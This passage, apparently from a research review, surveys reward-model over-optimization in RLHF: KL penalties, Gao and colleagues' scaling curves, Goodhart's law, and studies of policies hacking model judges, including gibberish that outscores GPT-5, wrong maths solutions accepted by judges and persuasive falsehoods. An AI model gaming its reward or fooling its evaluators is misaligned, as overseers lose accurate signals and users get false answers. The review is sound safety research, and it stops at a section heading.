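Language models are trained to give real text a high probability. Since probabilities add up to 1, a model that gives more probability to plausible text has less left for gibberish. Suppose a weak model gives each token of a nonsense string a probability of 1 in 5,000, and a better model gives each token 1 in 50,000. Over 133 tokens, the string becomes 306 nats less likely, so at b = 0.1 it would need about 31 more points.

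The penalty for a skilled falsehood can fall for the opposite reason. A weak model seldom produces a consistent argument with a plausible invented study. If it does so once in a million tries, and a better model does so once in 150, the penalty for making such an answer routine falls from about 1.4 points to 0.5. The better model will also produce more examples for training to reinforce.

This second effect depends on the question, because a better model also knows more true answers. The falsehood's probability matters relative to that of the best honest answer. On questions the model can answer well, the honest answer may gain more probability than the falsehood does. Training on good examples before RLHF may widen the gap. The falsehood's relative probability is most likely to rise on questions where the model has learned to write like an expert but can't yet find the right answer. By Steinhardt's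 argument, deception should increase reward on much the same tasks.

The argument also doesn't apply to every adversarial input. A KL penalty depends on how improbable an output is, regardless of whether people would reject it. Padding, needless jargon and vague reassurance are all common in ordinary text. If a reward model overrates them and raters don't, they are adversarial inputs, and their penalty may be no larger than that for a persuasive falsehood. Some strange outputs may also incur only a small penalty. Once a model has repeated a phrase several times, another repetition may become likely, so a long repetitive answer could be penalized far less than random tokens. Better language models therefore make the most bizarre adversarial inputs harder to reach, but fluent ones may remain easy to reach.

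### Training without a KL penalty

In 2025 and 2026, many published training recipes left out the KL penalty. *DAPO* dropped it, arguing that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trains a model for science and mathematics problems, dropped it because a copy of the reference model did not fit in the memory of the team's two processors. *HybridResearcher* (2026), a recipe for research agents, also omits it.

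According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still use the penalty. *DAPO* drops it, and the difference has much to do with the kind of reward. *DAPO* gives 1 point for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, and it avoids reward models because policies tend to exploit them. A program that checks the answer doesn't reward a nonsense string, so the success of such recipes is weak evidence that developers can safely drop the penalty when they train on a learned objective. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, does use a reward model, but only in the last stage of training, so that the policy has less time to exploit it.

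*Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, is a more useful test because it combines both kinds of reward. About a fifth of its roughly 105,000 training prompts are general chat, and a model judge scores the answers from 0 to 1. The team removed the KL penalty and reported no over-optimization, but one result makes this uncertain. When the team extended the training of its 32-billion-parameter model from 750 to 2,300 steps, scores in mathematics and instruction following rose, while the score on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark that also uses a model judge, fell from 74.2 to 69.1. It had been 78.6 before reinforcement learning. Over-optimization of the training judge could have caused the fall, but so could the large amount of mathematics and code in the training. The smaller model's AlpacaEval score rose slightly, from 50.6 to 52.1.

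*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that without a KL penalty, the objective no longer refers to the starting model. The policy may still stay close to that model because it learns from its own outputs. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested this by training dozens of models on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They trained some by reinforcement, with a reward only for success and no KL penalty, and others to imitate a fixed set of example answers. At the same level of skill on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement had moved less from the starting model and lost less of their earlier ability.

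The researchers then compared four training methods to find the cause. Two used the model's own outputs and two used outputs from elsewhere, and one method in each pair also learned from wrong answers. The methods that used the model's own outputs caused less drift, whether or not they also learned from wrong answers.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with models of up to eight billion parameters. They trained models with a penalty weight of 0.05 and with no penalty, and found a similar balance between learning the new task and forgetting old ones, except in Llama models learning to follow instructions. Their evidence about drift is indirect because this comparison measured forgetting, not KL divergence.

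Shenfeld and colleagues also proved that, under idealised conditions and with a reward that is either 0 or 1, training without a penalty leads to the fully successful policy closest to the starting one. If the policy can represent any distribution, it stops producing rejected outputs and keeps the rest in their original proportions. Suppose a model starts with 20% correct answers, 5% falsehoods that the grader accepts and 75% answers that the grader rejects. After training, it gives 80% correct answers and 20% accepted falsehoods, and it has drifted by only ln 4, or about 1.4 nats. A nonsense string that the grader would accept also becomes four times as likely, but its starting probability was so close to zero that, in this idealised case, the trained model still almost never produces it.

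The theorem does not extend to an ordinary reward model, whose scores have no fixed maximum. The policy can keep drifting toward outputs with slightly higher scores. As b approaches zero, the formula for π\* puts all the probability on the highest-scoring output, however strange it is. The main limits are then sampling and the length of training. Gao and colleagues did most of their reinforcement learning runs without a KL penalty, and those runs still over-optimized. Adding a penalty had much the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early.

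Even with checkable rewards, the evidence that policies stay close is mixed. *FIPO* (2026) cites an analysis in which reinforcement learning left the model's output distribution unchanged at more than 98% of tokens. But reasoning models often write more than 10,000 tokens, and a change of 1 nat at 2% of 10,000 tokens would total 200 nats. *APO* (2025) compared training with and without the penalty on a model that handles images and text. Without the penalty, reasoning improved faster at first but later declined, while the penalised model kept improving. The unpenalised model also did consistently worse on general benchmarks.

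## Do larger policies over-optimize a fixed reward model more?

Larger policies probably don't over-optimize a fixed reward model much more than smaller ones, judging by the few experiments that test this directly. If a larger policy is a stronger optimizer, it should exploit the reward model's errors sooner or end up with a wider gap between proxy and gold reward. The first experiment to train policies of different sizes against the same reward model found almost no difference between two sizes, and later ones give mixed results. The clearest cases of more capable policies doing more damage come from hand-written rewards.

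### A model in place of the raters

Gao and colleagues needed far more preference labels than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. For each comparison, a policy generated two answers to a prompt, and the researchers labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons and used 90,000 to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The policies were GPT-3 models already trained on human examples of following instructions.

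The team then optimized policies against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and recorded both scores along the way.

One of the test prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which had a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, and the gold reward rose back to 0.55. Results for single questions vary erratically, but the averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

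### The two curves

Gao and colleagues measured drift by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, they found that

gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

and for reinforcement learning,

gold reward = d × (a − b × ln d)

The gold reward is measured in standard deviations of the gold scores and is zero for the starting policy. The constant a describes how much the gold reward gains from drift, and b how strongly further drift cancels that gain. (This b is unrelated to the penalty weight in the previous section.) Both constants depend on the reward model.

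With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best-of-n curve gives a gold reward of 0.8 at d = 1. The reward peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, falls back to 0.8 at d = 4 and reaches zero at d = 5, where the output is no better than before optimization. In general, the peak is at d = a/(2b) and its height is a²/(4b), so halving b doubles both. In our example, the peak would then be at d = 5, with a gold reward of 2.5.

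Because d is the square root of the divergence, doubling d quadruples the divergence, from 6.25 nats to 25. Best-of-n reaches 6.25 nats with about 1,400 samples but needs about 200 billion to reach 25. With a reward model that good, nobody would draw enough samples to see the gold reward fall.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), so its peak is much more sensitive to b. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gold reward peaks at 1.36 after about 7 nats. Lowering b to 0.4 moves the peak to about 20 nats and raises the peak reward to 1.79.

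The researchers chose the best-of-n law after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the gold reward for up to 60,000. The other law is probably wrong very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

With the policy held at 1.2 billion parameters, *b* fell steadily as the reward model grew. For reinforcement learning, the same value of *a* fit the results for every reward model size. With a larger reward model, the policy therefore drifted further before the gold reward peaked, and the peak was higher.

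Gao and colleagues tested a KL penalty using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, because the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had drifted. At a given drift, the penalised runs had a higher proxy reward but no measurable gain in gold reward. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

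### Five times the parameters, the same peak

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, both optimized against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. The researchers had expected the larger policy to over-optimize substantially faster, but both policies reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. A 3-billion-parameter reward model gave similar results.

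After the same number of training steps, the larger policy had drifted slightly less than the smaller one. Comparing the policies by KL divergence alone would not show this, because a policy that drifts faster can peak at the same KL divergence after fewer steps.

The researchers suggest that the two sizes behaved alike because the formula for the best KL-penalised policy multiplies the starting policy's probabilities by a factor that depends only on the reward. A larger policy starts from a better model of how people write, but the reward reweights its outputs by the same rule. Extra parameters would therefore improve the starting point without adding pressure on the reward model. This remains a hypothesis because training only approximates the formula.

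This result counts against the simplest version of the argument that stronger policies find more adversarial inputs. It is not evidence about systematic bias, which the set-up left out. The researchers acknowledge that comparing only two policy sizes, one five times as large as the other, cannot rule out a trend over a wider range.

Even so, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) cites the result as one reason for running its experiments on a single policy of 410 million parameters. Aouad and colleagues varied the size of the proxy reward model but left tests with policy training for future work.

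### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Gao and colleagues interpret the curves using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart's law. Its four types differ in why the proxy reward stops tracking the gold reward.

Regressional Goodhart comes from random noise, as in Yudkowsky's argument. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, both follow bell curves with an average of zero, and the noise has the same variance as the gold reward. An output with a proxy reward of 4 then has an expected gold reward of 2, because selection favours lucky noise as much as real quality. In general

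expected gold reward = proxy reward × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

With noise of this kind, the expected gold reward never falls as the proxy reward rises, so the noise can't explain a curve that peaks and then declines.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization leads the policy to produce outputs outside the range the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after extra length stops helping. The researchers think this is the main cause of the decline and of the constant b. If so, the fall in b with reward model size would mean that larger reward models are more robust on unfamiliar outputs.

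Causal Goodhart occurs when a feature correlates with quality but does not cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length, but padding an answer does not make it more informative. In these experiments, causal Goodhart would look much like regressional Goodhart.

The fourth type is adversarial Goodhart, in which a policy deliberately manipulates the reward model. Gao and colleagues thought their models could not do this, so their curves describe errors that a policy runs into because training rewards them. A policy that could work out where the errors are might exploit them more than the curves predict, and Gao and colleagues note that such manipulation could produce sudden changes that break their trends.

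### When people write the reward by hand

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) had reported sudden changes of that kind earlier the same year, in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained policies in four simulations: road traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards, trained networks of different sizes on each, and measured the results with a separate true reward. The largest networks had a hundred to ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

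In one traffic simulation, the policy controls a car that must merge onto a busy highway. The true goal is a short average commute, and the proxy is a high average speed. Small networks merge, which slows the cars behind a little. Larger networks stop the car on the ramp and leave it there. Cars on the highway keep moving fast, so average speed rises, but the average commute gets much longer because the people in the stopped car never arrive. The behavior changes abruptly at a certain network size, with little warning in the results for smaller networks.

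Larger networks lowered the true reward for five of the nine proxies, and in four of those five the drop was sudden. In the COVID simulation, for example, the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions. Larger networks imposed strict rules earlier, before hospitals showed signs of an outbreak. This kept both infections and average restrictions low, but such rules would be hard to defend to the public.

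In most cases the proxy and the true reward were still positively correlated, so a high correlation is no guarantee of safety.

The other four proxies did no such harm as networks grew. One rewarded the Riverraid plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, whereas the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more, although some policies found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level. Another Riverraid proxy put too little weight on smooth movement. It caused no problem as the network grew, but longer training against it, another form of capability, eventually lowered the true reward.

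Three differences between the set-ups may explain why size mattered so much more here than for Gao and colleagues, though neither team tested these explanations. First, the range of sizes was far wider. A network with a single hidden layer of four units could handle the highway merge acceptably, but a network that small may be unable to exploit a loophole that a larger one finds. Second, the policies began untrained, rather than from a human-like policy that would have made strange behaviour unlikely. Third, a hand-written reward can contain one large loophole that is always available, whereas a reward model's errors are scattered over many kinds of output.

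The hand-written rewards also fit neither of the two failures exactly, because they don't imitate anyone's judgments. The stopped car resembles an adversarial input because anyone watching would object to it. But as with a systematic bias, more data wouldn't remove the error, because the error is in the formula the designers wrote.

A larger experiment with hand-written rewards found the opposite trend. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models of 2 to 32 billion parameters to decide whether to answer or refuse, given an image and a question. The reward depended only on the form of the response and strongly favoured refusal. The share of outputs that a much larger model judged to be reward hacking fell from 42.6% for the 2-billion-parameter model to 33.2%, 19.1% and 18.3% for the successively larger ones.

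Larger models were less prone to the crude shortcut, but reinforcement learning on a bad reward still made the largest model's responses worse in 54.9% of cases. When the researchers added a check for keywords from a reference answer, this fell to 26.4%.

### Small models and easy features

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) also seems to show larger models over-optimizing less, but its experiments change more than the policy. The researchers trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, none of which needs a separate reward model. They varied how far each model could drift from its starting point, and used GPT-4 to compare its summaries with human ones.

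Performance rose and then fell as drift increased, much as in the earlier experiments with reward models. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest under the same settings and over-optimized almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimized less, and hardly at all under one of the three methods. In runs with little restriction on drift, performance often peaked after a quarter of the training data and then declined.

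Part of the reason may be that weaker models rely more on simple features. A model trained with DPO has an implicit reward, which is proportional to the log of how much more likely training has made a given output. Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of the variation in this reward could be explained by the output's length alone. Length explained much more of it for the smallest model than for the two larger ones. It also explained more when they allowed less drift, at every model size. They hypothesize that a model with limited capacity learns the easiest pattern in the preferences and extends it too far.

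But in DPO the policy and the implicit reward model are the same network. Enlarging it makes the policy stronger and the learned objective better, so this comparison cannot show how a larger policy would affect a fixed reward model. It is closer to a developer scaling up everything together.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a simple shortcut. After preference training, a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters began nearly all its answers with "Unfortunately" and soon followed with "However". Many of the answers were truthful, so the model had apparently learned a style that earned reward regardless of content.

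### Direct tests from 2026

Few studies have varied policy size while keeping the judge fixed. Three from 2026 do so for language models. All three use model judges, whereas the earlier work used reward models that output a single number.

The test with the largest policies comes from Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, checked each answer against criteria written for that question, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it accepted. Three stronger models from different companies checked the answers against the same criteria, for evaluation only.

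The researchers took the criteria that each policy had newly satisfied since the last checkpoint, according to the judge, and calculated the share that all three stronger models rejected. For every policy size, this share was about 39% early in training and rose by about 25 percentage points during training. The larger policies gave better answers according to the stronger models, but their share of false gains grew just as fast as that of the smaller policies.

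These results extend Gao and colleagues' finding to larger models and a different kind of learned objective. The reward from the stronger models peaked at step 250 for the smallest policy, step 200 for the middle one and step 400 for the largest, so larger policies did not consistently peak earlier. The largest policy's training ended at step 400, so its reward might have peaked later with more training.

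Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found evidence of the opposite with one kind of judge. They trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories, using a form of DPO in which a judge compares fresh pairs of stories from the current policy. The judge had 4 billion parameters, and a 32-billion-parameter model was the gold standard. One version of the judge wrote out its reasoning before its verdict, and another gave only the verdict.

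Under the reasoning judge, the two smallest policies peaked at about step 460, near the end of training. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320. The largest policy reached the highest peak of the four, but it did so around step 130 and then declined. Under the judge that gave only verdicts, larger policies did better, and the largest peaked at about step 450.

These results show that a larger policy can over-optimize sooner, but the effect may disappear when the judge changes. A peak at an earlier training step is weaker evidence than a peak at a lower KL divergence, because a larger policy might just learn faster and reach the same divergence in fewer steps. The two versions of the judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference in results.

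The gold standard is also a weakness because it came from the same model family as the judges and gave only verdicts, so it may share errors with the verdict-only judge. In one run with that judge, 94% of the stories at the policy's peak opened with the same line, and the gold model still rated them highly. When Raychev and colleagues had a different large model compare stories trained under the two kinds of judge, it chose those from the verdict-only judge in 42 of 80 cases, too close to an even split to confirm that judge's advantage.

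*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained the smallest policies discussed here, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. A frozen model judge estimated whether each solution was right without seeing the correct answer. Training used no KL penalty. Wang measured the rise in the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers as a share of the largest possible rise. For example, if a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers at first and 60% later, the rise is 40 points out of a possible 80, or 50%.

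The table gives the results for the four judges that Wang tested with both policies. "Onset" is the training step at which this measure reached 30%, and "level" is its average over steps 101 to 150.

| Judge | Onset, 0.5B policy | Onset, 1.5B policy | Level, 0.5B policy | Level, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 14 | 17 | 98% | 97% |
| Qwen 3B | 17 | 23 | 82% | 65% |
| Llama 3B | 19 | 34 | 83% | 80% |
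| Qwen 7B | 49 | 45 | 37% | 41% |

The larger policy fooled three of the four judges later than the smaller one did. With the strongest judge, the two policies reached this threshold in about the same number of steps, but the larger one reached a 50% threshold in about half as many steps as the smaller. Each pair had only two to four runs, so the small differences may be due to chance. The differences between judges are much larger than those between policies. Across all 12 pairs of policy and judge that Wang tried, the better a judge could tell right answers from wrong ones before training, the less it was fooled by the end.

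The policies fooled the judges with plausible solutions, not nonsense. The 7-billion-parameter judge, for example, accepted a tidy solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. Anyone who checked the sum would reject it, but a KL penalty would have done little to prevent it because it looks like ordinary text. The smaller policy needed only about 5 to 7 nats of drift to reach the 30% threshold with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge. Wang also found no clear gain in accuracy on new problems from training against any of the judges. The experiment therefore tests how quickly a policy exploits errors the judges had from the start, not over-optimization in the strict sense, where the gold reward rises before it falls.

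### Is it the policy, or the gap?

Some researchers expect the difference in ability between policy and judge to matter more than the size of either. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one of Google's Gemini models on mathematics with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The policy soon became better at the problems than its judge. The reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and the policy exploited an even weaker judge faster.

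That result fits an explanation based on the gap between policy and judge, but it also fits the simpler explanation that weaker judges are easier to fool. Wang tried to separate the two. A 3-billion-parameter judge is about six times as large as the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, and a 7-billion-parameter judge is about five times as large as the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. If the gap determined how soon a policy reached the 30% threshold, the smaller policy should have taken at least as long as the larger one. Instead it reached the threshold 2.6 times sooner. But in all but one of the 12 pairs, the judge was at least as large as the policy, and the one smaller judge was about as good at the problems as the policy it judged. So the test covers little of the situation that worries people most, where the policy is far more capable than its judge.

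*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) covers the widest range of large policies, with models of 9, 32 and about 200 billion parameters trained using a reward model of fixed size. Larger policies gained less from the training, as Gao and colleagues had found with much smaller ones. Hou and colleagues measured benchmark performance, not the gap between proxy and gold reward, so the smaller gains could mean that larger policies exploited the reward model more or that they had less left to learn from it.

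None of these experiments shows over-optimization of a fixed learned objective rising steadily with policy size. They could still miss a threshold like the one on the highway ramp. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports something similar for language models in one environment. Visible hacking appeared only at sizes where the model could also predict what its evaluator would accept. The hacking rate was 48% at 7 billion parameters and 65% at 14 billion. Training models to follow instructions seemed to strengthen their ability to predict the evaluator, while safety training could partly suppress the hacking. A low rate of hacking may therefore mean that a model can exploit its evaluator but seldom does.

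## Do better reward models leave fewer flaws to find?

Ordinary training seems to find fewer flaws in better reward models, but a deliberate search can still find severe flaws in the best public ones. The answer therefore depends on which outputs we test. Average accuracy is how often a reward model judges correctly on a fixed set of typical outputs. Accuracy on current outputs is how often it correctly judges what the policy is writing at that point in training. Worst-case accuracy depends on the largest error it makes on any possible output, including outputs no policy has ever written.

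A reward model can be accurate on average and still fail under optimization. Suppose it judges 99.99% of outputs correctly and gives the rest absurdly high scores. If we keep the highest-scoring of 100 draws, we get a bad output about 1% of the time. With 10,000 draws we get one 63% of the time, and with 100,000 almost always.

### What a benchmark score predicts

Researchers usually compare reward models by average accuracy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, and for most of them a reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The top model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1 over six areas. It scored 98.4 at recognising answers that stay on topic, but only 66.3 at checking precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

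The researchers then used each of 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from one language model. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with how well the picked answers did on other tests. Picking the best of 16 causes only about 1.8 nats of drift, so these were all ordinary answers like those in a benchmark.

Benchmark scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 of the reward models. Those with low scores tended to produce worse policies, but reward models scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Some of the highest-scoring models hardly improved the policy, mainly because they and the policy started from different fine-tuned versions of the same base model. The researchers conclude that good benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good results.

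*R-Align* (2026) trained policies with two model judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had similar accuracy on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily under both judges. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general knowledge, science, code and instruction following, while the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Since the judges had similar average accuracy, they probably differed in how well they judged the outputs the policies produced during training.

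Large differences in average accuracy do seem to matter. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied four reward models for image generators and found that the weaker ones were more prone to reward hacking. The reward models predicted human choices with 60% to 88% accuracy. Training a generator on the weakest model alone raised that model's score by 7.3% in 400 steps, while the most accurate model's score fell by 4.4%. Another accurate model's score rose by 6.2%, perhaps because, like the weakest model, it measures how well a picture matches its description.

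### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

The reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2 has very poor worst-case accuracy. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to search for nonsense that the model would score highly. They ran two versions of the search against this model and two against a related model built on Qwen. For each search, they collected 800 outputs on 100 new prompts and compared the outputs' scores with those of GPT-5's answers.

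| Text | Average score, Llama-based model | Average score, Qwen-based model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reference answers | +17.48 | +8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Nonsense from the first search | +33.64 | +16.86 |
| Nonsense from the second search | +43.78 | +14.81 |

The top-ranked model scored 97.6% of the outputs from the first search, and all of those from the second, above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. The outputs were repeated fragments of code and of several languages. Under the usual formula for converting scores into predicted choices, a lead of 26.3 points means that people would prefer the nonsense with odds of about 260 billion to one. The model overrates particular patterns that random sampling almost never produces. The low scores for random tokens show that it does not overrate unfamiliar text in general.

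These are clear adversarial inputs, but the test does not show that normal training reaches them. Zhang and colleagues used no KL penalty. They also applied a fixed token remapping to the policy's output, which turned ordinary language into gibberish before the reward model scored it. The reward model was therefore scoring gibberish from the first step, whereas a policy in normal training would have to write the gibberish itself.

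A KL penalty would probably discourage that. With a penalty weight of 0.1, a lead of 26.3 points can offset 263 nats of extra improbability. Over the maximum output length of 2,048 tokens, that is about 0.13 nats per token, while the nonsense string that Kwa and colleagues found for the Starling reward model came to about 10. The comparison is rough, because repeated fragments can become quite likely once a text has started to repeat them. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how likely an ordinary model would be to write their strings.

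The outputs from the first search against the top-ranked model also had to be long to score well. When the researchers cut them off at 1,792 tokens, the average score dropped to about +7, well below GPT-5's. A policy that happened to produce only the beginning of such an output would have gained nothing from it.

The search, however, used a standard training algorithm and only the reward model's scores. At the start of the second search, about 1% of the outputs beat GPT-5's answers, and training raised this to 100%. If a policy began producing gibberish for some other reason, the reward model might well reinforce it.

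### Flaws in readable text

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) searched without remapping, so their results are closer to normal training. They trained a policy to write answers that one reward model scores highly and a second scores very low. They counted an attack as successful if the first reward model preferred an answer that human judges considered worse than the alternative. For comparison, they trained policies in the usual way, but for three times the number of steps that gave the best results.

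| Reward model | Success of the deliberate attack | Success of ordinary over-optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 20% |
| Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion parameters | 79% | 18% |

The largest reward model resisted attacks only slightly better than one a fifth its size, and each model had its own weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter model did not penalize gibberish in the middle of a long answer, and the largest one scored text without punctuation too highly. Attacks on one model rarely worked on another.

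Ordinary training found far fewer flaws, even when it went on much too long. The 18% to 24% in the last column may also be too high, since a reward model can rank two similar answers wrongly by chance. In a separate test that used a gold reward model instead of human judges, Bukharin and colleagues counted an answer as a success only if its proxy reward was above average and its gold reward was exceptionally low. The deliberate attack succeeded on every new prompt, while ordinary over-optimization succeeded on 1.3% of them. Most of the over-optimized answers were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting.

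### How many comparisons does another nat need?

Developers can improve a reward model by making it larger, which lets the policy drift further before the gold reward peaks, or by collecting more comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimization. Quadrupling the data raised the gold reward substantially, but making four passes through the same data left it unchanged.

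The limit that Aouad and colleagues put on the gold reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of ln M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. The part that depends on M comes from counting responses:

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. If a share p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, about 2pM of the compared responses are relevant.
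2. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of these 2pM.
3. If quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of N responses is on average at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean. Putting 2pM in place of N gives the limit.

(The exact formula has 1 + 2pM, which covers the case where no compared response is relevant.)

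Useful drift therefore ends at about ln(2pM) nats, so each extra nat takes e (about 2.7) times as many comparisons. If 300,000 comparisons support 6.4 nats, the gain is at most 3.6 standard deviations. Supporting ten more nats would take e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as many comparisons, or 6.6 billion, and would raise the maximum gain only to 5.7 standard deviations.

Under the model's assumptions, each extra nat requires at least 2.7 times as much data. To prove that a policy can achieve such gains, Aouad and colleagues constructed a dataset that compares every pair within one group of responses. In that dataset, M comparisons cover only about √(2M) responses, so each extra nat requires about 7.4 times as much data.

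The model assumes that the quality of each response is independent of the others, that developers choose which pairs to compare before they know anything about the rewards or the prompts the policy will face, and that the starting policy favours good responses no more than bad ones. Real comparisons may be more informative, because developers can use what they have learned so far to choose the next pairs.

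The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. They optimized by best-of-n, with up to 8,192 draws, and by reweighting the same samples to imitate training with a KL penalty, without training any policies. For the smallest proxy, the predicted form explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for growth in proportion to ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The results are therefore strong evidence that returns diminish quickly. They are weaker evidence for the exact formula, though it also fitted the two larger proxies best.

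The experiment also doesn't match the proof. The researchers measured the gains on new prompts with new responses. If qualities were truly independent, the comparisons would give no information about these, so all of the measured gain came from generalisation, which the proof's model leaves out. The formula may therefore fit for a different reason than the proof gives, and we should be cautious about extending it to billions of comparisons.

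Choosing comparisons during training may greatly reduce the number needed. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, updated the reward model and a 9-billion-parameter policy after every 64 comparisons, and used the reward model's uncertainty to decide which answers to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their method matched ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000 comparisons of the starting policy's answers. They project that with a million comparisons it would match ordinary RLHF with a billion.

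By Aouad and colleagues' formula, a tenfold saving is worth about 2.3 nats of useful drift and a thousandfold saving about 6.9. This weakens Gleave's worry that people could not supply corrections fast enough, although the larger saving is an extrapolation. In the experiment, a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro made the choices in place of human raters and also judged the results, so the experiment could not reveal problems caused by human error.

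### Collecting feedback in rounds

Developers can also pause training periodically, collect comparisons of the policy's latest outputs and train a new reward model. This directly improves the reward model's accuracy on those outputs. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their curve for reinforcement learning, d × (a − b × ln d), where d is again the square root of the KL divergence.

Suppose the developers cover the same distance d in k equal rounds. Each round covers d/k and adds

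(d/k) × (a − b × ln(d/k))

to the gold reward. Since ln(d/k) = ln d − ln k, the k rounds together give

d × (a − b × ln d + b × ln k)

This is b × d × ln k more than a single round gives. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, a single round reaches its peak gold reward of 1.36 at d = 2.7. Four rounds over the same distance would give 3.24.

The derivation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues warn that it must break down when there are too many rounds, because each round then covers a very small distance, where the curve is unreliable. If the policy is allowed to drift far enough, the formula implies that k rounds multiply the highest achievable gold reward by k, so a hundred rounds could reach 136 standard deviations, which is absurd. The extra term contains b but not a, and b mainly reflects errors on unfamiliar outputs. Random noise in the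 reward model affects a, so new rounds would not reduce the loss it causes.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested four rounds of RLHF, each with new comparisons on 1,000 prompts. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled the comparisons, and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters. Over-optimization shrank over the rounds, but for most methods the gains diminished after the third, and a small amount remained after the fourth in every version. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far helped greatly.

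Restarting the policy from the original model in each round worked reliably, while policies that built on the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimization. This gives some support to Gleave's concern that a temporary error in the reward can have lasting effects, although the experiment measured answer quality, not deception. The experiment also doesn't directly test the formula, because distances don't accumulate across rounds when the policy restarts.

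In this experiment the labeler was right by definition, so every new comparison moved the reward model closer to the truth. Human raters can make the same mistake each time, so in every round they may prefer an answer that cites an invented clinical trial.

### Training the reward model on attacks

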